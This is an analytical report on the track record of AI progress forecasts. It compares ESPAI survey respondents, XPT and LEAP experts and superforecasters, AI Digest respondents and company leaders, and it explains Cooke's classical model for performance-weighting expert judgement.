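The 2022 survey included some tasks that AI had already done, because AI Impacts kept the whole 2016 list so that the rounds would be comparable. In 2019 the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker, including a World Series of Poker champion. Three judges agreed that this met the task's standard of playing "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", but the median forecast in 2022 was 2027. Respondents also gave 2025 for grouping images of unfamiliar objects and for writing simple Python code, both of which AI had done in 2021, according to Alexander.

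These answers may partly reflect how the question was asked rather than ignorance. People who are asked when something will happen naturally assume that it hasn't happened yet, and may think they have misunderstood the task if they believe it has. To avoid this problem, Alexander looked at five tasks that AI first did with the release of ChatGPT, less than four months after the survey closed. Respondents had put them between four and ten years away, about as far away as the other hard tasks.

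The five ChatGPT tasks are a good check on the trick-question explanation, because nobody outside the laboratories could have thought they were already done. But they are also a harsh test of the forecasts. A task counts as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so all five were already feasible when respondents answered, and the correct answer was zero years. To get this right, respondents would have needed to know what laboratories were about to release, and few conference authors could have known that.

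Respondents have less excuse for missing a result published in 2019. They probably missed it because ESPAI assigns tasks at random, so most people who get the poker question don't work on games and may know little about recent research in that area. Asking researchers about their own specialty would test expert knowledge better, but it would leave fewer answers for each task.

Alexander suggests that the good results for 2016 and the bad ones for 2022 have the same cause. Respondents may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for the task's difficulty, such as five to ten for a medium one, whatever the year of the survey. In 2016 they put the history essay seven years away, which he judges exactly right. In 2022 they put it three years away, but it was only months away.

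If respondents had specific dates in mind, their forecasts should have stayed the same between rounds unless they learned something new, whereas if they were only thinking of a number of years away, the forecasts should have moved six years later. The forecast for the median task moved three years later. Some of this shift could be a sensible response to slow progress in games and robotics. But forecasts also moved later for tasks that AI was about to do, so at least part of the accuracy in 2016 was probably luck.

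### Fine-tuning, the Putnam and the Riemann hypothesis

AI Impacts added seven tasks in 2023, most of them closer to professional work than the old ones. AI must do all seven "without more input from humans", so whether it has succeeded depends on the exact wording.

| Task | Date for a 50% chance | Help allowed | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open language model | By 2028 (2023 round) | A one-sentence description | Done |
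| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 (2016); 2027 (2022) | Not specified | Done |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (2024) | A list of problems | Done with some guidance |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 (2016); 2037 (2022) | None, and AI must also choose the theorems | Partly done |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to make it better at something. In the survey's version, the system must download an open-source language model and improve its score on a benchmark chosen in advance. AI Impacts listed this among the notable forecasts of the 2023 round, along with building a payment website from scratch and faking a new song by Taylor Swift. PostTrainBench, a test launched in December 2025, gives AI agents a small open model, a benchmark and ten hours on one processor. Leading agents have raised the models'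 scores without help. The test's instructions are slightly longer than one sentence, but this hardly changes the task. The 2028 date was therefore too late by two years or more, which is a modest error.

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Its problems are very hard but have known solutions. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. The 2016 respondents' forecast was about 25 years too late, while the 2022 respondents' forecast was off by about two years. This shows that respondents can revise a date by decades when they have reason to.

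The most dramatic miss was the forecast for solving a famous open problem. In the 2023 questionnaire, the task is to solve one problem from a given list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, the median respondent in the 2024 round expected an AI system to do this in about 2054. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

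On a strict reading, this doesn't satisfy the survey's wording, because Levent Alpöge gave Claude more input than a list of problems. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Other results from the same autumn come closer on this point. In October, OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That is almost exactly the procedure in the questionnaire, though few of the problems are as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. It would be hard to argue that the task is still decades away, since "feasible" only requires that a leading laboratory could do it within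 a year.

The same manuscripts don't complete the last task in the table, because people chose the problems. Short labels such as "AI does research mathematics" would make both tasks look finished.

A median of 2054 does not mean that respondents thought an early solution impossible. If their probabilities followed the simplest curve with a 50% date 30 years away, they gave a solution by the end of 2026 a chance of:

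> 1 − 2^(−2/30) = 0.045

The forecast would then score (1 − 0.045)² = 0.91, close to the worst possible score of 1. But events with a 4.5% chance happen about once in 22 times, so we can't conclude from this miss alone that the respondents were badly calibrated.

Todd made a similar mistake, giving a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. This was partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. The survey's respondents evidently expected such a gap too, since the 2023 group thought AI would probably match the best Putnam entrants within ten years but expected it to solve famous open problems much later. AI went from solving the first kind of problem to solving the second in about a year.

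### Why early results make forecasters look slow

An event that comes early exposes a late forecast at once, but a forecast that was too early can't fail until its date has passed. Suppose that respondents give 100 tasks a 50% chance of being done within ten years, and that they are perfectly calibrated. With the same simple curve, the number done after three years would be about:

> 100 × (1 − 2^(−3/10)) = 19

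All 19 tasks would have been completed before their 50% dates, and none of the other 81 could be late yet. A journalist who looked only at the completed tasks would conclude that the experts had predicted too late a date every time, even though their forecasts were perfect. After ten years, 50 of the tasks would have been early and 50 late.

Alexander's count for 2022 has this problem. He reports that none of the tasks came later than respondents expected, but he was writing in 2023 and the earliest date they gave for any task was 2024, so none could have been late yet. The table of later tasks above has the same problem, because it mostly lists tasks that AI has now done. Scoring the 2023 round properly would require judging whether AI has done each of its 39 tasks, including wiring a house and running a 5-kilometre race against the fastest people.

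Levermore avoided this problem by comparing the number of tasks done, ten, with the number expected by the same day, nine. The 2022 round's forecasts still do badly by this method. Even if respondents had given each of the 32 tasks a 10% chance of being done by June 2023, they would have expected only about three to be done, but Alexander counted eight.

How surprising that is depends on whether the tasks were independent. If all 32 were, the chance of eight or more would be about 1%. But ChatGPT did five of the tasks at once. If those five were a single event with a 10% chance, and the other 27 were independent, the chance rises to between 5% and 6%. More overlap would raise it further. The evidence that respondents were too slow in 2022 is still fairly good, but much weaker than eight independent misses would be.

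A single advance can distort the 2016 score as well. Three of the six tasks that most worsened the respondents' score were answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer and explaining moves in a game, all of which Alexander dates to 2022. If ChatGPT had come out a few months later, Levermore would probably have ruled that AI could do none of the three. The respondents would then have looked much more skilful, because the same forecasts would have scored 0.14 instead of 0.21.

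The mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 probably overlap in the same way. Models that can reason through long proofs do well on the Putnam, open problems and new theorems, so the three forecasts that were too late may reflect one mistake about how quickly such reasoning would improve. The mistake was large, but counting it three times would make the survey look less reliable than it was.

### From narrow tasks to HLMI

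Levermore thinks the 2016 results should make people trust the experts' longer forecasts slightly more. He found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades. The results since then should largely cancel that increase in trust, but they don't show how far off the HLMI date is.

Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the 2016 respondents expected in writing and coding, but more slowly in games and robotics. By early 2023, AI had still not done four of the seven tasks with a rounded forecast of 50%, all of which involved playing games or folding laundry. HLMI covers every task, so its date depends on the slowest kind of progress. A survey's forecasts can therefore be decades too late for mathematics and still too early for HLMI, if physical work turns out to be the last kind of work AI masters.

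Adjusting the HLMI date in proportion to the error on a single task would be a mistake. The 2024 respondents put a famous open problem 30 years away, and AI solved one within two years. Dividing the 2023 respondents' 24-year forecast for HLMI by the same factor of 15 would put it in 2025, and it did not arrive then. The 2023 respondents also expected HLMI to arrive before AI solved such a problem, but AI solved one first. They apparently thought famous mathematics was one of the hardest things a machine could do, so the early solution is stronger evidence against that belief than evidence that HLMI is close.

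Individual track records may not help much either, because the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between researchers' near-term and long-term dates. Relying on the researchers who were right about the Putnam would therefore not necessarily change the predicted date for HLMI or make it more accurate.

Progress in coding and mathematics could still bring HLMI closer by speeding up AI research. An AI researcher's job is largely programming, mathematics and running experiments, where respondents' recent forecasts have been too late. If AI does more of this work than they expected, progress in robotics and other slow areas could also speed up. The 2047 forecast is therefore more likely to be too late than too early, though the surveys' record is not a sound basis for choosing a new date.

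Physical tasks will be the most useful ones to check next. In 2023 respondents thought that by 2033 machines would probably be able to assemble any Lego set and fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee. They expected wiring a new house to take longer. If robots do these things years earlier than predicted, that will be a much stronger reason to bring the HLMI date forward than AI proving another theorem would be.

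## Experts, superforecasters and the public on the same questions

ESPAI surveys only published AI researchers, so its record can't show whether anyone else would have forecast better. To find out whether expertise in AI improves forecasts, researchers have to ask different groups the same questions at the same time, then wait for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and has been doing it since 2025 in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

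### How the tournament worked

XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. The others were specialists in the threats under discussion, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and typically worked in universities, research laboratories or think tanks. Participants debated 59 questions. The institute also gives the total as 172, probably because many questions covered several dates.

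*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report that relies on XPT for its estimates of biological catastrophe, describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and forecast again. Finally, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with a specialist team, and the members argued and forecast once more. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

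Merging the teams tested whether they disagreed because one side lacked facts the other had. The specialists could share what they knew, and the superforecasters had a reason to use it. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Either they had few decisive facts to share, or they were relying partly on intuitions about the field that they couldn't turn into an argument.

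### What the participants expected of AI

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute released *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a paper on the forecasts it could already score, which covered 38 questions. Four of the questions concerned results that AI systems went on to achieve. The institute's summary of the paper, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on those four.

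| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams from high school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

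Both groups did badly. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' probability earns a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. But the experts were less wrong all four times, and one can work out how much that should count. Treat each group as a single forecaster and multiply its four probabilities:

> experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 = 0.0020
>
> superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.000031

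The four outcomes were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence for the experts if the outcomes were independent, but all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they count as only one piece of evidence, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1, which is a modest reason to prefer the experts.

The experts' lead disappears on the other questions. Experts and superforecasters both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The median expert forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the median superforecaster forecast was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 60 times the true amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Across all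 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average participant ahead of about 84% of the field. The median forecasts of AI progress were still inaccurate, because most participants erred in the same direction.

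Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, also beat the individual forecasters. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median forecasts may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but there was no sign that they beat extending the trend.

### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

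Experts and superforecasters disagreed by a factor of about eight over the chance of human extinction from AI, and many people hoped that the two groups' records on short-run forecasts would show which to believe. Sarma and colleagues give the same reason for tracking different types of forecaster, calling the results a key input for weighting long-range forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions resolved so far and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

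This result is weak evidence about which group is right. Forecasting the price of hydrogen well does not show insight into AI, and a score over 38 mixed questions may hide a connection that exists for AI alone. The participants were also similar in skill, which makes any correlation with skill hard to detect. More questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would strongly favour the experts, but a no would only slightly favour the superforecasters.

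### A panel with regular questions

LEAP frequently surveys experts on shorter-range questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom the institute selected because policymakers would be likely to consult them. They include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and policy specialists. Researchers could qualify for ESPAI with a single paper at an eligible conference.

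The panel also has 60 superforecasters. Most of them ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015, and the rest did very well on a public forecasting site. About a thousand members of the public answer the same questions.

Each wave of questions has a theme. The first three, in the summer and autumn of 2025, covered general AI progress, science, and the adoption of AI. Later waves have covered AI research itself, robotics, the economy, security, timelines and catastrophic risks. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, versus about 16 for ESPAI, and wrote explanations averaging 92 words. Superforecasters tended to write more, and nearly half of their explanations were over 100 words, compared with a quarter of the experts'.

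The experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) are a broad group. Of the 277 who answered, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the other 157 were economists or staff at policy think tanks. An economist may well know more than a machine-learning researcher about how fast firms will adopt AI, but comparing these experts with superforecasters only partly compares insiders with outsiders.

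### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The outcomes of several LEAP forecasts are already known or nearly known, though most of their deadlines have not yet passed. Todd reports the outcomes for mathematics and work, and the institute reports those for coding and time horizons.

| Measure | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Experts 75% and public 50%, by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
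| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section (programming problems) | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and public 3, by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most expected 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The programming result is based on very few problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached in a few weeks the score that the median expert expected in five years. A reader pointed out below the post that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five (33%), while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The median forecast for 2026 (14%) was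 equivalent to about two problems. The forecast was too low, and Todd gives an even higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, but percentages based on 15 problems are less precise than they sound.

METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, here 80%. It was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the wave closed. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 and nearly reached the other groups' medians.

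The panel's answers to that wave were also hard to reconcile. A rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means the horizon doubles about every seven months. But the median expert gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030, and a rise from 3.4 hours to eight in the three or four years after 2026 means doubling only about every three years. Medians of separate questions needn't describe any one person's view, but these imply that progress would slow sharply almost as soon as the near-term forecast ended, which nothing in the recent trend suggested.

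The forecast for work is less wrong than it looks. Respondents saw a starting value of 2% for late 2024, taken from an early draft of a study, so a forecast of 4% meant a doubling. A later version of that study put the starting value between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right and comparable with the 5.7%, the share grew by only about 40%, and the forecast was too low because the organisers had given respondents a starting value that was too low.

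Experts did better on the Millennium Prize problems. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before. Alpöge also found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and Lean's community certified it in November. That proof counts as well, so the 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16. ESPAI's respondents had predicted a solution around 2054, though their version of the task allowed AI less help.

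### The gap between experts and superforecasters closes

In LEAP's first waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026, this had partly reversed. The median superforecaster expected an eight-hour time horizon by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the public by 2037.

The institute also repeated a question from the first wave, which asked how AI will rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological impact. Credit cards are a 7 on this scale and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', roughly halving the gap between the two groups.

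Experts and superforecasters now give almost the same dates for artificial general intelligence. The question defines it as a commercial system that beats very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. The superforecasters' year was 2047.

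These dates assume that it happens at all. Given the 80% chance that it does, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or about 63%. The experts' conditional answers were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional date for a 50% chance falls around 2057.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

One group outside these panels did better on benchmarks. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, invited its readers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such trends, analysed the results with the organisers. The 421 respondents were self-selected and came mostly through social media and a newsletter. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly.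 They therefore expected much faster progress than ESPAI's respondents and were more worried about its effects.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
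| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than it looks in the table, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organisers updated the starting values several weeks after the survey opened. Even so, this mostly junior group came close to the actual score. Todd, answering LEAP months later, forecast only 32% even for the end of 2026, and his forecast was higher than most of that panel's.

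The group probably did well because its members expected rapid progress, which then occurred, rather than because they had deep knowledge of AI. Within the group, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the others but were no more accurate. Those who expected HLMI later were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. As in XPT, short-run accuracy was not associated with any particular view of the long run.

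Even these enthusiasts expected about half the revenue that the companies earned. The starting value was out of date because it used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but this explains only part of the error. The correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and respondents who gave reasons often assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling that total gives about $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew nearly fivefold.

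Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale. According to Todd, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the total at $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Todd forecast $225 billion by the end of the year, though he thinks that may be too high.

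### Todd's ranking and the record of company leaders

In an October 2026 comparison, Todd ranked superforecasters and the public last, behind AI experts, and judged company leaders only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

His ranking is an informed reading of selected forecasts and doesn't use a common score. Most of his examples come from mathematics, software and revenue, where AI has advanced fastest, and none come from robotics. Several have deadlines that hadn't arrived when he wrote, which makes forecasters look too slow, as it did in Alexander's count for 2022. He was also judging his own forecasts, because he sits on the LEAP panel. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, which critics dismissed as repeating the companies' hype, so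 he had an interest in finding that almost everyone expected too little. But he also reports that two of his five formal forecasts were much too slow, and he calls his estimate for famous mathematical problems "woefully off".

A harsher verdict on company leaders comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that records prominent predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders:

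- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The two assessments conflict less than they appear to. The website collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. It also counts predictions that come true a year late as misses, while Todd gives credit for such predictions. Neither method can show whether leaders are well calibrated, because leaders seldom attach probabilities to their predictions.

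Under Todd's rule, events take up to three times as long as promised. That is a small error when the promise was six months, but if the same factor held for an event that a leader expects in five years, it could take 15 years. Murphy and colleagues note that the leaders of frontier laboratories predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and that most of the panel rejects dates this early. The leaders' better record over months is weak support for those dates, especially because their knowledge of their companies' unreleased models and product plans helps much less in predicting events several years away.

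### Why experts led and why nearly everyone was too slow

There is little evidence that inside knowledge explains the experts' lead in XPT. If it mattered much, LEAP's computer scientists and industry staff should forecast differently from its economists and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences, which were rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters have also since caught up with the experts, even though they are not AI researchers.

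Optimism about technology explains more of the experts' advantage on AI than inside knowledge does. XPT's experts expected faster progress than its superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The superforecasters' reliance on the past probably contributed too, since it worked well for most of XPT's questions but made their forecasts of AI benchmarks less accurate. Their larger revisions in 2026 suggest that they noticed this. XPT had only four AI outcomes, so inside knowledge may still have given the experts a modest advantage.

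The error that the groups shared, underestimating AI progress, needs a different explanation. Todd attributes much of his own error to a speed-up in progress after 2024. In early 2025 the speed-up could still have been temporary, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable at the time. But forecasters had also underestimated progress before 2024, which the speed-up can't explain. Steinhardt, who began commissioning forecasts of AI benchmarks in 2021, wrote in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the first results were at the far high end of what forecasters expected, and that experts he talked to had underestimated progress too.

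Todd's other explanation, which applies to both periods, is that people tend to add where they should multiply. Suppose that a model scores 2% on a benchmark and 4% six months later. Someone who expects it to gain two points every six months will forecast 8% a year after the second score and 12% after two years. If they expected the score to keep doubling, they would forecast 16% and 64%. The doubling has to stop before 100%, and nobody knows in advance where it will slow down, but when a score is low the additive forecast can be wrong by a factor of five within two years.

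Some mistakes had more specific causes that had little to do with misreading a trend. Respondents to the AI Digest survey who explained their low forecasts for Cybench often thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. OpenAI also raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which respondents had given only a 30% chance, partly because they underestimated how much the models could help people without expertise.

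### Where forecasters were right or expected too much

Forecasts of AI's wider economic effects have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Some of them may have been right because they underestimated what AI can do. But Todd expected rapid progress and still wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while, so we can't tell from a correct GDP forecast whether the forecaster understood AI or underestimated it.

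The AI Digest respondents, who expected a great deal from AI, overestimated by a factor of three the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. A few forecast more than 5%, some because they expected AI to disrupt the job market. The respondents also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they knew that companies train their models to do well on it.

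LEAP's forecasts for work could show whether experts' optimism makes their forecasts as accurate for the economy as it has for benchmarks. The median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States in 2030, and the median member of the public expects 10%. If the share keeps rising by 1.6 percentage points a year, as it did in 2025 on the corrected figures, it will be about 14% at the end of 2030, between the two forecasts. If it keeps growing by 40% a year, it will be about 30%, and both groups' forecasts will again have been too low.

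## Other methods of eliciting expert judgement

ESPAI asks each researcher a few questions, allows no discussion and counts everyone's answers equally. In fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology, where experts also have to estimate things that nobody can yet measure, researchers often test the experts, let them see one another's reasoning or interview them at length. Some of these methods are now being tried for questions about AI.

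### Weighting experts by test questions

A simple average gives a researcher with good judgement no more influence than one who is guessing. Cooke's classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, is meant to correct this. As Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*, experts answer test questions from their own field alongside the study's main questions. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analysts do, or will before the study ends.

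For each question, an expert gives three values. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance for the middle one and a 95% chance for the highest. Across the questions, the four ranges these values create should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

The calibration score measures how well the results match those percentages. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula. Let *N* be the number of test questions, pₖ the probability that belongs to range *k*, and sₖ the share of true answers that fell there:

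> T = 2N × (sum of sₖ × ln(sₖ/pₖ) over the four ranges)

An empty range adds nothing to *T*. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. Analysts read this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. The first expert's 5–50% and 50–95% ranges contain five true values each. The second expert's four ranges contain 3, 2, 2 and 3.

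> First expert: T = 20 × [2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45)] = 2.1, which gives a score of 0.55
>
> Second expert: T = 20 × [2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)] = 15.0, which gives a score of 0.002

Six of the ten true values fell outside the second expert's ranges, which should have missed only one, so this expert was far too confident. The first expert was slightly too cautious. Ranges that contained 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values would have scored 0.83.

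Calibrated answers can still be too vague to be useful, so the model also has an information score:

> information = average over the questions of (sum of pₖ × ln(pₖ/rₖ) over the four ranges)

Here rₖ is the width of range *k* as a share of the question's whole interval. That interval covers every value the experts gave and the true answer, plus a margin of 10% at each end. If the interval for a question about a benchmark score runs from 0 to 100%, an expert who answers 20%, 50% and 80% gets 0.23, while one who answers 40%, 50% and 60% gets 1.15.

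The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. If the well-calibrated expert in the example always gave the wide ranges and the overconfident one the narrow ranges, the well-calibrated expert would still get about 60 times as much weight. In real studies too, calibration usually affects the weights much more than information does, because information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude.

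One study used the model to estimate how much invasive species cost the Great Lakes region. Nine experts answered 13 test questions, and their calibration scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45. The model gave all the weight to two of them. Weighting all nine equally produced similar median estimates, but the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

### Whether performance weights work

Colson and Cooke collected 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 that used the model. Of 320 established experts, only 87 had calibration scores above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. These results are a good reason to test experts before trusting their stated uncertainty.

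The case for using the scores as weights is less clear. Colson and Cooke judged performance weights and equal weights by calibration multiplied by information, and performance weights did better in 31 of the 33 studies. In an older collection, they did better in 44 of 45. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the older comparison used the same test questions and the same formula to set the weights and to judge them. The comparison across the 33 studies has this weakness too.

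It is fairer to set the weights using some of the test questions and judge them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

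They won because their ranges were narrower. Their information scores were about double those of equal weights, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. That trade-off may suit someone who needs a precise estimate, but a government preparing for a surprise should probably prefer equal weights, because a range that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide.

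There is also evidence that performance weights improve the central estimate. Colson and Cooke cite a separate analysis of the older studies, in which the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74% of comparisons. Cooke invented the method and has an interest in its success, but he and Colson report the loss of calibration plainly.

Simpler ways of choosing which experts to trust have performed badly. Colson and Cooke review six panels in which experts rated one another. The ratings matched years of experience and publication records but not performance. Weighting experts by citations sometimes produced very poor calibration. There is therefore little reason to expect better forecasts from an AI survey that gives extra weight to the most cited authors.

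### Finding test questions about AI

Good test questions have to be close to the real ones. General-knowledge questions don't work, because experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they judge questions in their own field. Colson and Cooke suggest unpublished data and forthcoming reports as sources of test questions.

Analysts could ask experts many such questions about AI. Experts could estimate a laboratory's unpublished evaluation results, for example, or forecast benchmark scores and company revenues due within months. LEAP already collects forecasts of this kind.

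Test questions that resemble a question about HLMI are much harder to find. Colson and Cooke's ideal target is the toxicity of a new substance in humans, where researchers can't run the experiment but have measurements from other animals. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the arrival of machines that can do every task. In XPT, accuracy on short-range questions had no clear connection with beliefs about long-run risk. Weighting experts by how well they predict next year's benchmark results may therefore improve forecasts for the year after without improving forecasts of when HLMI will arrive.

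The answers to test questions about AI also tend to depend on the general pace of progress, so an expert who misjudges that pace can get many of them wrong. Calleo shows that this problem makes well-calibrated experts look poorly calibrated. In simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

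A rough correction replaces the number of questions with the equivalent number of independent questions. If the ten questions in the earlier example were equivalent to only five, both values of *T* would halve. The second expert's score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.06 and the first expert's from 0.55 to 0.79, reducing the ratio between them from about 300 to 14. Adding more questions has limited benefit. By Calleo's calculation, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions.

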